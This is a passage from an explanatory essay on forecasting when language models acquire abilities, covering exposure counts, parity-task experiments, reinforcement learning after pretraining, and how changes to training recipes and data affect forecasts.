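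The researchers also built a task that rules out differences in frequency. The model reads 16 bits and has to produce 16 new ones, each the parity of three of the originals. Every example includes all 16 parities, so they are equally common. The model still learned them one at a time, in sudden jumps, and the order changed with the random initial weights. When the researchers biased the attention towards the right bits, the model learned the whole task almost at once, so without that help it had apparently needed most of the exposures to learn which bits to attend to.

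This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that the loss on a given token drops at about the same time in repeated runs. The results may differ because many tokens depend on words and phrases that any run will learn from their frequency, while Baherwani and colleagues chose abilities that require a particular attention pattern. They also dated most abilities with a single prompt, which probably makes the dates more variable than averaging over many prompts would.

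For such abilities, it would be better to forecast the probability that a model of a given size has learned the ability by a given point in training than to forecast a single date. Estimating this probability would take several training runs, because one run can learn the ability early and another never learn it, even when the corpus, and therefore the frequency, is the same. Missing prerequisites can also prevent learning, as they did in the parity tasks.

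### Skills learned after pretraining

Counts from a text corpus apply only to pretraining. Developers usually follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training algorithm makes successful attempts more likely. This stage teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that pretraining loss can help forecast how strong a model will be when pretraining ends, but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

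Reinforcement learning can make a large difference to a model's capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o scored 127 on a general measure of capability and o3 scored 149, and Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

Most of the text a model learns from during this stage consists of its own attempts, which do not exist before training, so how often it practises each skill can be counted only once training is under way. A model that never solves a certain kind of problem gets no successful attempts to learn from, however often the problem appears. The number of useful exposures therefore depends on what the model can already do, as in AlphaZero's games against itself.

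### When the recipe changes

Within pretraining, the forecast assumes that the recipe stays the same, but recipes have been changing quickly. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same text from OpenAI's own code, which the models had not trained on.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to this record. From 2022 to early 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After a break in February 2026, it fell by about 0.156 a year, or 7.1 times as fast. A forecaster extending the earlier line would have expected one year of progress at the later rate to take about seven years.

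The record does not show how much exposure thresholds changed, because it plots loss against release date and so combines better recipes with larger models, more computation and different data. A LessWrong user argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that the break came when the delayed research and the larger training runs arrived together. If so, the pace may slow again once the backlog is used up. Whatever the cause, someone trying to predict when a skill would be learned could not have foreseen the break from the earlier models' data.

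Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the effects of better data and better model recipes at a small scale. They took a public recipe and a public corpus from each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on combinations of the two. They compared the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions, since losses on different datasets are not comparable. Better data reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, a forecast for 2025 based on the data and recipe of 2019 would have overestimated the computation needed by a factor of about 44.

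The larger of these gains concerns the data, which a forecaster can examine before training. Newer corpora leave out much low-quality text, which raises the frequency of whatever remains. New counts would capture only that part of the change, because clearer explanations or more varied wording can lower τ without changing how often a fact appears. Removing junk can do the same, as it did for the biographies that Allen-Zhu and Li planted.

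A new training recipe leaves the order of learning unchanged if it multiplies every threshold by the same factor, as the switch to 4-bit arithmetic roughly did in Lu and Zhang's experiment. Changing the optimiser is riskier, because replacing gradient descent with Adam shortens the delay much more for rare items than for common ones. A forecaster would then have to measure again how learning time varies with frequency.

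A developer could plant invented facts at several known frequencies in a small training run to measure how many exposures a model needs to learn a fact under a new training recipe, and whether that number depends on frequency. The developer could then count real facts in the full corpus and use the result to predict when they will be learned. Results from small models have already predicted the order in which OLMo 2 models adopted strategies for comparing countries, which is some reason for optimism. The timing would be less certain, because the number of exposures needed also changes with model size, and the developer would need runs at several sizes to estimate by how much.
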